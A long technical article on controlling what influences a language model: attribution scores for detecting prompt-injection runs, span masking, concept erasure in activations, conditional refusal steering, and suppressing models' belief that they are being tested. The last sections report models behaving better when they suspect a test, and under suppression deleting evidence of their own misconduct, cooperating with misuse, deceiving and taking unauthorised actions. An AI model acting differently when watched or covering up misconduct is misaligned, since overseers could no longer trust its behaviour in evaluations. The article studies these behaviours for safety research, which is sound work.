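It also doesn't cover changes to the content itself. The bank wants to know what the model would do if the file said "Catholic" instead of "Hindu", and that change substitutes a different vector rather than adding a little noise.

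Xu and colleagues show that the two questions can have very different answers. Their example, adapted to the loan file, is a model with two possible outputs, "refuse" and "approve". The logit for "approve" is always 0, and the logit for "refuse" is $20u$, where $u$ is 1 for one religion and −1 for another. For the first religion, the model refuses with a probability of 99.9999998%. A little noise in $u$ hardly changes this, and the sensitivity that GIF measures is only 0.0000008, but changing the religion reverses the decision.

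The score generally shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of its output, even if the marked content caused that certainty. Such certainty is common in practice. For one in five of the outputs that Xu and colleagues collected from Qwen3-8B, the model gave all other tokens combined less than 1% of the probability.

GIF is more useful for flagging runs that break the rules. Štorek and colleagues used it to find the 50 tokens that most influenced an agent's actions, then scored each run by how many of those tokens were planted instructions or private data. Averaged over six models, a run that broke the rules scored higher than one that did not 91% and 92% of the time on two prompt injection benchmarks, but only 75% of the time on a privacy leak benchmark, where guessing would give 50% on each. The test used the benchmarks' own markings of the dangerous text, which an operator would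 not have.

Computing the scores with a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, gave almost the same detection results as using GPT-OSS-120B, the model that had produced the actions. The small model lets the alarm run with little compute, but the theorem then covers the small model's computation, not GPT-OSS-120B's.

Xu and colleagues' tool, Sightline, instead learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that a model used an input. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, it correctly cleared between 44% and 66% of those that did not. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels, and no attack got past the checks.

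The 1% is an average over calls similar to those used to set the threshold, and an attacker can write text that is unlike them. If a system drops a label based on such a score without rerunning the model, every miss is a leak.

### Why not delete the text first?

If the passage is deleted before the model receives the text, nothing the model computes can depend on it. This holds for any architecture, regardless of rounding or caching, and it works with models an operator can use only through a company's servers. Deletion also saves computation and can hide that the passage existed, which the span veto cannot do. If one trusted step handles every document and nobody who uses the model's output may see the passage, the bank should delete it.

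Russinovich gives several reasons to prefer a mask in other situations. Markers stay with the text when a system cuts documents into pieces and retrieves them later, so the server that runs the model can enforce the rule even if no earlier step did. Positions don't change, so a reference to a place in the document points to the same place for the model and for a person reading the full version. An operator can switch the veto on and off for one passage and measure exactly how the answer changes.

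A server that can find the markers can also get the first two advantages without a mask, by overwriting the passage with filler of the same length before running the model. This keeps every position and hides the content as completely as a mask would. The filler may affect the answer, but its effect is the same whatever the passage contained.

A mask is harder to replace when different parts of one computation have different permissions. In CASE, for example, the model had to read the question while reasoning but not while answering. Similarly, the law firm's server could process the contract once with the veto on, so that the cache entries for later paragraphs contain nothing from the confidential clause. The model could then read the clause directly from that cache when answering the partner's question, but not when answering the colleague's. The partner's answer might be slightly worse,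 because the model would have processed the later paragraphs without the clause.

Neither method helps when the task requires the content. Russinovich notes that the veto makes text harmless but also unusable. If an assistant has to summarise an untrusted email, some model must read it, and an isolated model without tools is a better choice than the model that decides what to do.

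## Can a concept be removed from a model's activations?

Masks and trust labels work only on text that someone has marked, so they cannot stop a model from inferring the applicant's religion from the name or the line about the temple. An activation edit instead changes the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. If the model represents religion in a recognisable way, the edit can alter that representation at every token, whatever text produced it.

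### Finding a direction for the concept

Most edits assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the residual stream, and that an activation lies further along it the more strongly the concept is present. The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, did this for a model's judgement that an argument is valid:

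$$v^\ell = \mu^\ell_{+} - \mu^\ell_{-}$$

Here $\mu^\ell_{+}$ is the average activation at layer $\ell$ over the arguments that the model called valid, and $\mu^\ell_{-}$ is the average over those it called invalid. For the bank, the two groups would be files from applicants of two religions. Anything else that differs between the groups on average also affects the direction. If one group in the sample has lower incomes, part of the "religion" direction reflects that difference in income.

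A linear probe supplies another candidate direction. The probe gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h + b$, and training adjusts $w$ until the scores separate the two groups. The groups are easiest to tell apart along $w$, but the model may use a different direction for the concept.

Both methods need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder finds directions without them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions $d_i$:

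$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

For any one token, nearly all the $f_i$ are zero. Researchers look at the texts where an $f_i$ is large and guess what its direction stands for. They can then remove that feature by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from the activation. But the dictionary may split religion into dozens of features, such as one for each faith or festival, and an operator would have to find them all. The rebuilt activation also never quite matches the original, and the difference may carry the concept too.

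### Steering and ablation in two dimensions

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to every activation:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction. With $u = v/\lVert v \rVert$, the same direction scaled to length one, the formula is

$$h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u.$$

Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, combine the two by removing the component and then adding a chosen amount back. They measure the component from a neutral reference point rather than from zero.

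Suppose that activations have only two numbers, and that files from religion A average (4, 3) while files from religion B average (1, −1). The difference of means is $v = (3, 4)$, its length is 5, and $u = (0.6, 0.8)$. The component of A's average along $u$ is $0.6 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 3 = 4.8$, and the component of B's average is −0.2. The table shows what each edit does to the two averages:

| Edit | Religion A | Religion B |
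|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | (1, −1) |
| Steering with $\alpha = -1$ | (1, −1) | (−2, −5) |
| Ablation | (1.12, −0.84) | (1.12, −0.84) |
| Ablation measured from the overall average | (2.5, 1) | (2.5, 1) |

Steering makes an A file look like a B file, but it moves the B files by the same amount, so the gap between the groups is still (3, 4). A probe retrained on the steered activations would separate the groups as easily as before. Steering by a fixed vector can therefore shift a model's behaviour in one direction, but it cannot make that behaviour independent of religion.

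Ablation closes the gap between the averages. But plain ablation also moves every activation away from the overall average of (2.5, 1), which may give later layers inputs unlike any in training. Measuring the component from the overall average avoids this shift.

### LEACE

Closing the gap between averages is also the aim of LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, designed to do so with the smallest possible change. Let $X$ be the activation and $Z$ the concept's label. Among all edits $r$ that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE chooses the one that solves

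$$\min_r \; \mathbb{E}\,\lVert r(X) - X \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = 0.$$

For a concept with two values, the solution simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{w \cdot (x-\mu)}{w \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the difference of means, $\mu$ is the overall average and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, assumed here to be invertible. LEACE measures how much of the concept an activation seems to contain with one vector, $w$, and subtracts that amount along another, $\delta$. Ablation uses the same vector for both jobs. Separating them lets LEACE allow for correlations between features and disturb the rest of the activation less.

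In the example, LEACE also brings both averages to (2.5, 1). A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so every linear probe now has the same average score for A and B. For any convex loss, including the standard losses used to train probes, spreading scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss. So no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activation and always gives the same answer.

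Belrose and colleagues tested this on short biographies encoded by BERT, an older language model. After they used LEACE to remove gender from the final layer, a linear classifier could predict gender no better than chance. A classifier for the person's profession still reached 77.3% accuracy, down from 79.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often their profession was correctly identified fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158, which reversed most of the reduction even though linear classifiers still couldn't predict gender better than chance.

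Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer of larger models, which they call concept scrubbing. Each edit changes what the next layer receives, so they fitted the edits in order from the first layer to the last. They chose to erase part of speech, such as noun or verb. This raised LLaMA 7B's prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier erasure method, which doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, worse than predicting tokens from their frequency alone (2.90). Erasing part of speech is a severe test because language models use grammar nearly everywhere. Erasing a narrower concept such as religion might raise the error much less, and Belrose and colleagues call for experiments on such concepts.

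### What a nonlinear reader can recover

Equal averages leave a great deal of room for a concept to hide. Take four files with these activations:

| File | Religion | Activation | Product of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 2 | A | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| 3 | B | (1, −1) | −1 |
| 4 | B | (−1, 1) | −1 |

The activations for each religion average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves them unchanged. In this XOR pattern, neither number alone gives any information about the religion, but the sign of their product always identifies it.

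LEACE's theorem also covers only a probe's average loss, not the number of correct answers, so a linear classifier with a hand-placed threshold can still do better than guessing. For example, labeling a file A whenever its two numbers add up to more than 1 gets three of the four files right.

A transformer also processes its activations nonlinearly. Its feed-forward networks can compute $\max(0, x_1+x_2) + \max(0, -x_1-x_2)$, which is 2 for both A files and 0 for both B files. After one such layer, religion lies along a single direction again. An eraser that guards only against linear probes may therefore leave the concept available to the next layer.

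Belrose and colleagues doubted that anyone could make a concept undetectable to every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless they knew in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activation could contain the concept in encrypted form.

### Erasing for nonlinear readers

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, still called this "largely an open problem". Their method learns a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match, not just their averages.

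Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, trained nonlinear classifiers to identify gender or race from activations that earlier methods had edited. On three datasets, even after the best of those methods, the classifiers were 8 to 14 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the larger group. Their method, Obliviator, brought accuracy close to that baseline on all three datasets. It edits activations in many small steps to minimise HSIC, a statistic that is zero only if the activation and the concept are independent. Obliviator removed less other information from larger models such as DeepSeek 7B, apparently because their unedited activations represent gender and profession more separately.

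In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced that loss further. They train an encoder to turn the activation into an erased version, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the erased version plus the concept's label. Training penalises rebuilding errors and any dependence between the erased version and the concept. The decoder already receives the label, so the encoder loses nothing by leaving gender out, but it has to keep everything else. The table compares the two methods on the biographies, at roughly equal levels of gender leakage:

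| Model that encoded the biographies | Accuracy at predicting gender | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B | 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The gender classifier's accuracy of 56% is about as good as guessing. For LLaMA, accuracy of 63% suggests that some gender information remains.

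Simai and colleagues also prove that if rebuilding is perfect and the erased version is fully independent of the concept, the erased version keeps everything except the concept and hides the concept from any reader. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation, which is rarely true of religion or gender. It also does not show that training ever meets the two conditions.

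Even if the erased representation is fully independent of religion, changing the religion in an applicant's file can still change the bank's answer. Suppose each file has some irrelevant property $s$, equally likely to be 1 or −1, and that religion is coded as $c = 1$ or $c = -1$. If the erased version is the single number $s \times c$, half the files in each religion get 1 and half get −1, so no probe can recover the religion from it. But changing the religion in one file flips the sign of its number, and a model that approved loans only for files with a 1 would reverse its decision. Simai and colleagues rule out such cases with an extra assumption, which holds if no two versions of the remaining information are equally likely.

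### Putting the edited activation back

Most of these experiments erase a concept from activations the model has already computed, then train separate classifiers on the result. An edited activation can affect the model's reasoning only if it is put back into the model for the remaining layers to process. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) point out in *MANCE* that Obliviator's output may not have the right number of entries to be put back.

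They also argue that natural activations fill only a small part of the available space and that an edit should stay near that part. Their method repeats the following steps:

1. Train a nonlinear probe for the concept.
2. Find the change to each activation that would most affect the probe's prediction.
3. Keep only the part of that change that runs along directions in which neighbouring natural activations vary.
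4. Use that direction for a small ablation, limited to a fraction of the distance to those neighbours.

Removing the most obvious trace of a concept can leave a subtler one for a new probe to find, so the probe needs regular retraining. Across 119 combinations of model, concept and test condition, the strongest version of MANCE did better than Obliviator when both did equal damage to other concepts. However, there is no proof that a different probe would fail to find the concept after MANCE is applied.

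Simai and colleagues tested their edits in a running model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make its text less toxic. Replacing whole activations with reconstructed ones could let small errors build up as the model wrote, so they kept the original activation and added only the difference between its non-toxic and toxic reconstructions. The average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, with a small rise in perplexity. A stronger edit lowered the score to 0.018 but doubled the perplexity. However, they made this edit at the last layer, just before the model chooses a word. All the earlier layers had already used unedited activations, so the experiment tests control of the model's output more than control of its reasoning.

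### When religion and income go together

An eraser can remove too much and too little at the same time if the concept is associated with something the model needs. Suppose 80% of applicants from religion A have high incomes, compared with 20% from religion B, and one number in the activation is 5 for applicants with high incomes and 0 for everyone else. The number averages 4 for A and 1 for B. Applicants with the same income have the same number whatever their religion, so religion has no influence of its own on it.

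LEACE requires equal averages. To get them while keeping the 5 points for income, an edit has to raise B's applicants by 3 relative to A's. This is the result:

| Applicant | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, religion A | 0 | 0 |
| Low income, religion B | 0 | 3 |
| High income, religion A | 5 | 5 |
| High income, religion B | 5 | 8 |

Both religions now average 4, but people with the same income differ by religion, which they did not before. The alternative is to remove the income signal altogether. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this conflict is unavoidable for linear readers. If the averages are the same for both religions at each income level, then the overall gap between the religions is

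$$(\pi_A - \pi_B)(m_{\text{high}} - m_{\text{low}}),$$

where $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the shares of applicants with high incomes and the $m$'s are the averages for each income level. The gap is zero only if the religions have equal shares or if income makes no difference.

This may help explain why unequal treatment returned in Belrose and colleagues' experiment. LEACE made the average activation over all women equal to the average over all men, but the retrained classifier could still use differences between women and men in the same profession.

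He and colleagues also found the problem in chest X-rays. The permitted task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, and the sensitive fact was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. LEACE had appeared to succeed when tested across all patients, because an attempt to detect the tube did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone.

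Their alternative equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance lost with LEACE, but someone who knows the diagnosis can still guess who had a tube. The bank could similarly equalise the averages across religions among applicants with similar finances. That is probably closer to what a fair lender wants than erasing everything that correlates with religion. With either method, the guarantee covers only the files used to fit the edit, and new applicants may differ.

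### Editing only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones if it applies to everything. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a test that decides whether to steer. Their method, CAST, uses a second direction, the condition vector $c$:

$$h' = h + f \cdot \alpha v, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h) > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

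The term $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation that lies along $c$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, so the test is whether the activation lines up closely enough with the condition. An automatic search picks the threshold $\theta$, the layer to check, and whether the edit is triggered above or below the threshold.

Lee and colleagues built a condition vector for harmful requests and tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. These are the shares that three of the models refused:

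| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, with CAST | Harmless, before | Harmless, with CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% | 90.7% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% | 86.2% | 5.2% | 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% | 83.3% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

The bank could put a similar condition in front of an ablation, so that files with no trace of religion pass through unchanged, but so would any file whose religious content the condition misses. The edit could also reveal that a file touches on religion, because whether it runs would depend on the content it is supposed to hide, much as a marked span remains visible under the span veto.

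CAST may also check its condition too early. Lee and colleagues describe conditions that can respond to text the model generates, but *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which ran CAST with its official code, reports that the check happens only while the model processes the prompt. Such a check would miss the applicant's religion if the model first infers it while writing its chain of thought.

### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

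The experiments that come closest to removing an influence on reasoning use logical arguments. For example, the argument "All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; therefore, all edible fruits are fruits" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. Like people, language models tend to accept such arguments because the conclusion is plausible, and to reject valid arguments whose conclusions are absurd. The designated content here is plausibility, and a model that reasoned without it would judge only the argument's form.

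Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, generated about 16,000 such arguments and tried to correct eight small models. They computed a steering vector from 2,400 of the arguments by subtracting a model's average activation on those it misjudged from its average on those it judged correctly. They added the vector about three-quarters of the way up the model, at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on 2,400 other arguments. The table shows accuracy and their measure of bias, the content effect, for models that received no worked examples:

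| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Content effect before | Content effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | 77.8% | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 73.3% | 74.1% | 32.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75.7% | 77.8% | 14.4 | 12.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 85.3% | 85.3% | 7.1 | 7.1 |
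| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |

Each row shows results for the steering strength that gave the best ratio of accuracy to content effect, so a strength fixed in advance would probably do worse. For two models, no strength improved that ratio.

These figures are weaker evidence about the influence of plausibility than they seem. The content effect averages two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. On a balanced set, a model that always answered "valid" would ignore content, yet it would have gaps of 0 and 100 points and score 50. A model that judged by plausibility alone would also score 50. Steering can therefore lower the score just by correcting a tendency to answer "valid" too often or too rarely. Valentino and colleagues found that negative strengths generally raised accuracy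 on valid arguments and positive strengths generally raised it on invalid arguments, as one would expect if the vector mainly shifted that tendency.

K-CAST, a variant of CAST, uses this pattern to try to help the two models that had not responded. It compares an argument's activation with stored activations from training, takes a vote among the most similar ones on whether the argument is valid, and sets the sign of the steering to match. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%, while Qwen 2.5 3B's stayed at 85.3%. But the vote is a classifier built from the correct answers, and the steering pushes the model towards the classifier's prediction. The Llama result therefore shows that the model's activations contained better information about validity than its answers reflected, but not that the model had stopped using plausibility.

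Steering also affected performance on other tasks. Gemma 2 9B became 8.6% worse at predicting English text, measured by perplexity, and its accuracy on ProntoQA, a different test of deduction, fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. The other two models tested, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 2.5 7B, changed less and improved slightly on ProntoQA.

### Why validity and plausibility are hard to separate

Bertolazzi and colleagues used a better measure. They compared accuracy on plausible and implausible conclusions, separately for valid and invalid arguments, and averaged the two effects of plausibility. A model that judges by plausibility alone scores 1, and one that always answers "valid" scores 0.

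Researchers computed a direction for validity and another for plausibility in ten models. In the two examined most closely, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the cosine similarity between the directions was 0.48 to 0.64, while directions for unrelated judgements were much less similar. Steering along the plausibility direction in late layers changed the models' verdicts on validity, and steering along the validity direction changed their verdicts on whether a statement was true. Across models and prompts, the bias of validity judgements by plausibility tended to be stronger when the two directions were more similar.

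This overlap limits ablation. If two directions have a cosine similarity of $k$, ablating one leaves $\sqrt{1-k^2}$ of the other's length. Ablating the plausibility direction in these models would leave 77% to 88% of the validity direction's length, so the edit would also weaken the validity judgements it was meant to protect.

Bertolazzi and colleagues added a vector to a model's activations instead of ablating plausibility. They averaged the activations while the model judged validity, subtracted the average from when it judged whether statements were true, and added 1.5 times the difference to each activation. In Qwen2.5-32B this lowered the bias from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made nearly as many mistakes as before, though they no longer depended much on plausibility. For Qwen3-14B they report that the bias fell from 0.213 to 0.043 and accuracy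 rose from 86.5% to 96.7%. The 96.7% figure matches, to two decimal places, their result for the same model with a chain of thought, so it may be a copying error.

Having the models write a chain of thought, with no edit to their activations, helped at least as much. It reduced Qwen2.5-32B's bias to 0.096 and raised its accuracy to 94.6%, and it reduced Qwen3-14B's bias to 0.014. But across the models, the directions for validity and plausibility were about as similar with a chain of thought as without one. The models relied less on plausibility but represented it in much the same way, so a probe or a measurement of directions would not have detected the improvement.

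### Ablating a concept during training

Editing activations during training can also shape what a model learns. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) ablates chosen directions while a model trains on new data, so that what it learns does not depend on them. The bank might use it to train a model on past loan decisions that favoured one religion.

The mechanism follows from the ablation formula. During training, later layers never receive any component along the direction $u$, so they cannot learn to respond to it. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the ablated activation, the gradient that reaches earlier layers through that activation is

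$$g - (u \cdot g)\,u.$$

The gradient passed back through the edit has no component along $u$ either, so training does not push earlier layers to write more of the concept there. But the past decisions still correlate with names and neighbourhoods, and the model can learn the same preference from those. When Belrose and colleagues suggested building erasure into training, they raised a related worry that the model might learn to encode the protected concept in a nonlinear form that the edit does not remove.

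### Edits and masks compared

Someone can apply a span veto without knowing what the content says, as long as they know where it is. An activation edit requires knowing how the model represents a concept internally, but not where the concept will appear, so it can target things that no span contains, such as a religion inferred from a name, a model's belief that it is being tested, or the "forbidden thoughts" that Lucassen describes.

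The veto's guarantee holds for any wording inside the span, but an edit removes only the parts of a concept's representation that someone has found. Suppose the bank fits its direction on files that state a religion outright, and a religion implied by a surname lies along a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the first. Ablating the first direction would leave the implied religion's vector at 80% of its original length. Later layers may also rebuild what an edit removes or compensate for it, whereas under the veto they could rebuild it only from permitted text.

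An edit is also harder to check than a veto. The veto's substitution test has no equivalent here, because an edited activation still varies with the file, and the tester has to decide how much of that variation reflects religion.

The bank could combine the methods by putting the sentence that states the religion under a span veto and using an edit for the name and the line about the temple, where a mask would also remove information the bank needs. Like a mask, the edit would have to apply from the first token that might carry the concept.

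## What happens when a model's belief that it is being tested is suppressed?

Anthropic has repeatedly used activation edits to suppress its most capable models' belief that they are being tested. "Belief" here means an internal representation that affects what the model does. A model can form this belief from many small clues, such as an implausible company name.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Before a release, developers put a model in invented situations where it could, for example, delete evidence of its own misconduct. If the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the model's low rates of deception. Suppressing a model's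 belief that it is being tested might show how it behaves without that belief.

### A model with a known answer

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried suppressing this belief in a model they had trained to act differently in tests. They first trained it on documents about itself. According to these documents, the model writes type hints (notes in Python code about the kind of data a variable holds) during evaluations but not in deployment, and a particular cue always means a test. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings.

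The finished model wrote type hints more often in tests than in deployment. Steering it towards deployment made it write code as it would when deployed, even when the prompt contained the cue that it was being tested. Telling it in the prompt that it was deployed did not have this effect.

Hua and colleagues computed the steering vector from the original model, before this training, so the vector could not contain the learned link between tests and type hints. They also knew how the trained model behaved in deployment, which nobody knows for a frontier model, so they could check whether steering reproduced that behaviour.

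Prompting can work better than steering, though. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that writes a special marker more often when the prompt presents a scenario as an evaluation. Adding a statement that the scenario was not an evaluation reduced the marker's frequency to almost zero, and steering vectors reduced it less. A statement that the model was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be under evaluation. The wording of the prompt may therefore explain part of the disagreement. Hua and colleagues' model had also learned that its cue always means a test, and a sentence in the prompt saying otherwise may not be enough to override that.

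### Claude Sonnet 4.5

For Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), researchers collected 14 directions that might represent the model's belief that it is being tested. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". Four of these features had become more active on tests of misbehaviour during training. Each of the remaining four directions was the difference between the model's activations on two short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

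The researchers steered against one direction at a time, at every token. They adjusted the strength by hand to get the largest visible effect without ruining the output, and left out responses that a classifier marked as garbled.

The main test had 100 invented scenarios, each with an opportunity to do something wrong. Without any edit, Sonnet 4.5 voiced the belief that it was being tested more than 80% of the time and never took a misaligned action. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it voice the belief significantly less often. The rate of misaligned actions rose to 8–9% at most, and for most directions it was 1–5% or stayed at zero. As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This reduced how often the model voiced the belief, but by less, and produced no misaligned actions.

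The control is weaker for the four directions derived from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale those vectors to the same length as the features. The 8–9% rate is also the highest of 14 attempts, and each percentage point in this test is one response. But if Anthropic tested each random feature on all 100 scenarios, none of about 1,000 control responses contained a misaligned action, so chance is unlikely to explain the strongest results.

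The effect varied widely between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unedited model always said it was being tested and never misbehaved. Suppressing the belief led to misaligned actions in one or a few of these scenarios. In a test about financial crimes, where the unedited model said it was being tested only 10% of the time, suppression never led to misaligned actions. Even under the most damaging edit, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which with no edit misbehaved in about 11% of the 100 main scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios.

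An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, which in some cases made it behave worse than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some, but not all, of the improvement in the model's behaviour over training.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic suspected that parts of its training had strengthened the model's belief that it was being tested, so it removed those parts for Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of training, Opus 4.5 still voiced the belief about as often as Sonnet 4.5. But according to its system card, suppressing the belief changed its behaviour less than it had changed Sonnet 4.5's, though the directions and tests differed slightly.

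The most comparable results across models come from automated audits, in which another AI model sets up situations meant to draw out bad behaviour:

| Model | Control vectors | Misaligned behaviour under suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Random features | Rose with several directions, the strongest well beyond the controls |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Random features | Rose modestly, but the controls had similar, weaker effects |
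| Claude Opus 4.6 | Neutral sentence pairs | Rose moderately with one direction out of four |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Neutral sentence pairs | Rose moderately with all three directions |

A neutral pair of prompts might contrast a train arriving at a station with a train leaving it. For testing directions that come from pairs of prompts, a direction from a neutral pair is a better control than a random feature, because it is made the same way and differs only in its subject.

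In Opus 4.6, most of the increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model and with harmful instructions from an operator. Anthropic found almost no misaligned actions in separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, even where the model said much less often that it thought it was being tested. In Mythos Preview, cooperation with misuse again rose the most. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no response scored above 4 out of 10. Suppressing the same three directions in Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly larger effect on deception and important omissions than in earlier models, though Anthropic still considered the effect modest.

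The edited models also behaved better than some unedited ones. Opus 4.6 under its most effective edit misbehaved more than an unedited Opus 4.5 but less than an unedited Sonnet 4.5. Mythos Preview under suppression behaved better than an unedited Opus 4.6.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced this belief significantly more often than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. For Claude Mythos 5, released the same month, Anthropic also steered against a related belief, that someone is grading the work, and found that this changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

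Researchers used a tool that translates activations into text on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes cases in which, according to the translation, the model thought it was in a fake environment testing whether it would refuse, and complied anyway. In others, it apparently recognised an opening for an unauthorised action and took it. So evaluation awareness doesn't always improve behaviour. A model that thinks nothing is at stake may behave worse, and suppressing its belief that it is being tested could make it more careful.

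### Did the belief go away?

A model that stops saying it is being tested has met only the weakest of the four standards for not using content. Anthropic also checked the activations of Opus 4.6. Researchers suppressed the direction that had worked best while the model went through the blackmail scenario, then sampled 50 tokens from each response and had a second model describe the activations at those tokens in words. The edit nearly eliminated voiced awareness. Signs of unvoiced awareness also became much less common, but they remained in a fairly high share of responses.

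That share is hard to interpret, because a response was counted if even one description mentioned a test. If the describing model wrongly mentioned a test on 1% of tokens, it would flag about 40% of responses from a model with no evaluation awareness. These errors would affect edited and unedited responses alike, so the drop in the share after editing is better evidence than the share itself.

The experiments may underestimate how much the belief reduced misbehaviour if some of the belief survives the edit, or overestimate it if the edit also damages the model's judgement. The rise in misbehaviour after the edit is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on the belief's effect.

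### Experiments on other models

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports one of the clearer results from outside Anthropic. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction that contrasts tests with deployment changed its behaviour on three tasks, and random vectors of the same size produced none of these changes. Accuracy on general tasks fell modestly.

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied Hua and colleagues' approach to a test of whether models favour their own survival. If models had been hiding this bias because they recognised the test, suppressing their belief that they were being tested should have made the bias larger. The bias did not grow in either of the two models that the researchers could edit and that voiced the belief often enough to measure. Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been more informative, since it voiced the belief in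 42.6% of its responses and showed little bias, but the researchers could not edit it.

Strong edits can also break a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), steering towards "evaluation" made models say more often that they were being tested, but at some strengths and layers Qwen3-32B returned empty responses. Slightly worse judgement in fluent text is much harder to notice than an empty response.

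### Missing belief, damage or something else

In one scenario used to test Sonnet 4.5, a company's AI assistant has been sharing confidential techniques with students, and a maintenance window gives it a chance to delete the files that prove this. The unedited model refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

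The unedited model may have refused partly because it believed, without saying so, that it was being tested. But the edited model didn't reason about the deletion at all, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves in such scenarios without an edit. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have put the model into a mode where it took every available action without much thought, or may have somewhat degraded its reasoning.

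The random controls make general damage a less likely explanation for the strongest results, but they don't rule it out. A meaningful direction may disrupt many computations unrelated to tests, even if a random direction of the same length has little effect on the model's later layers. Anthropic found that scores on biology questions were unchanged for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which shows that the edits left that kind of knowledge intact, but they could still have damaged ethical judgement.

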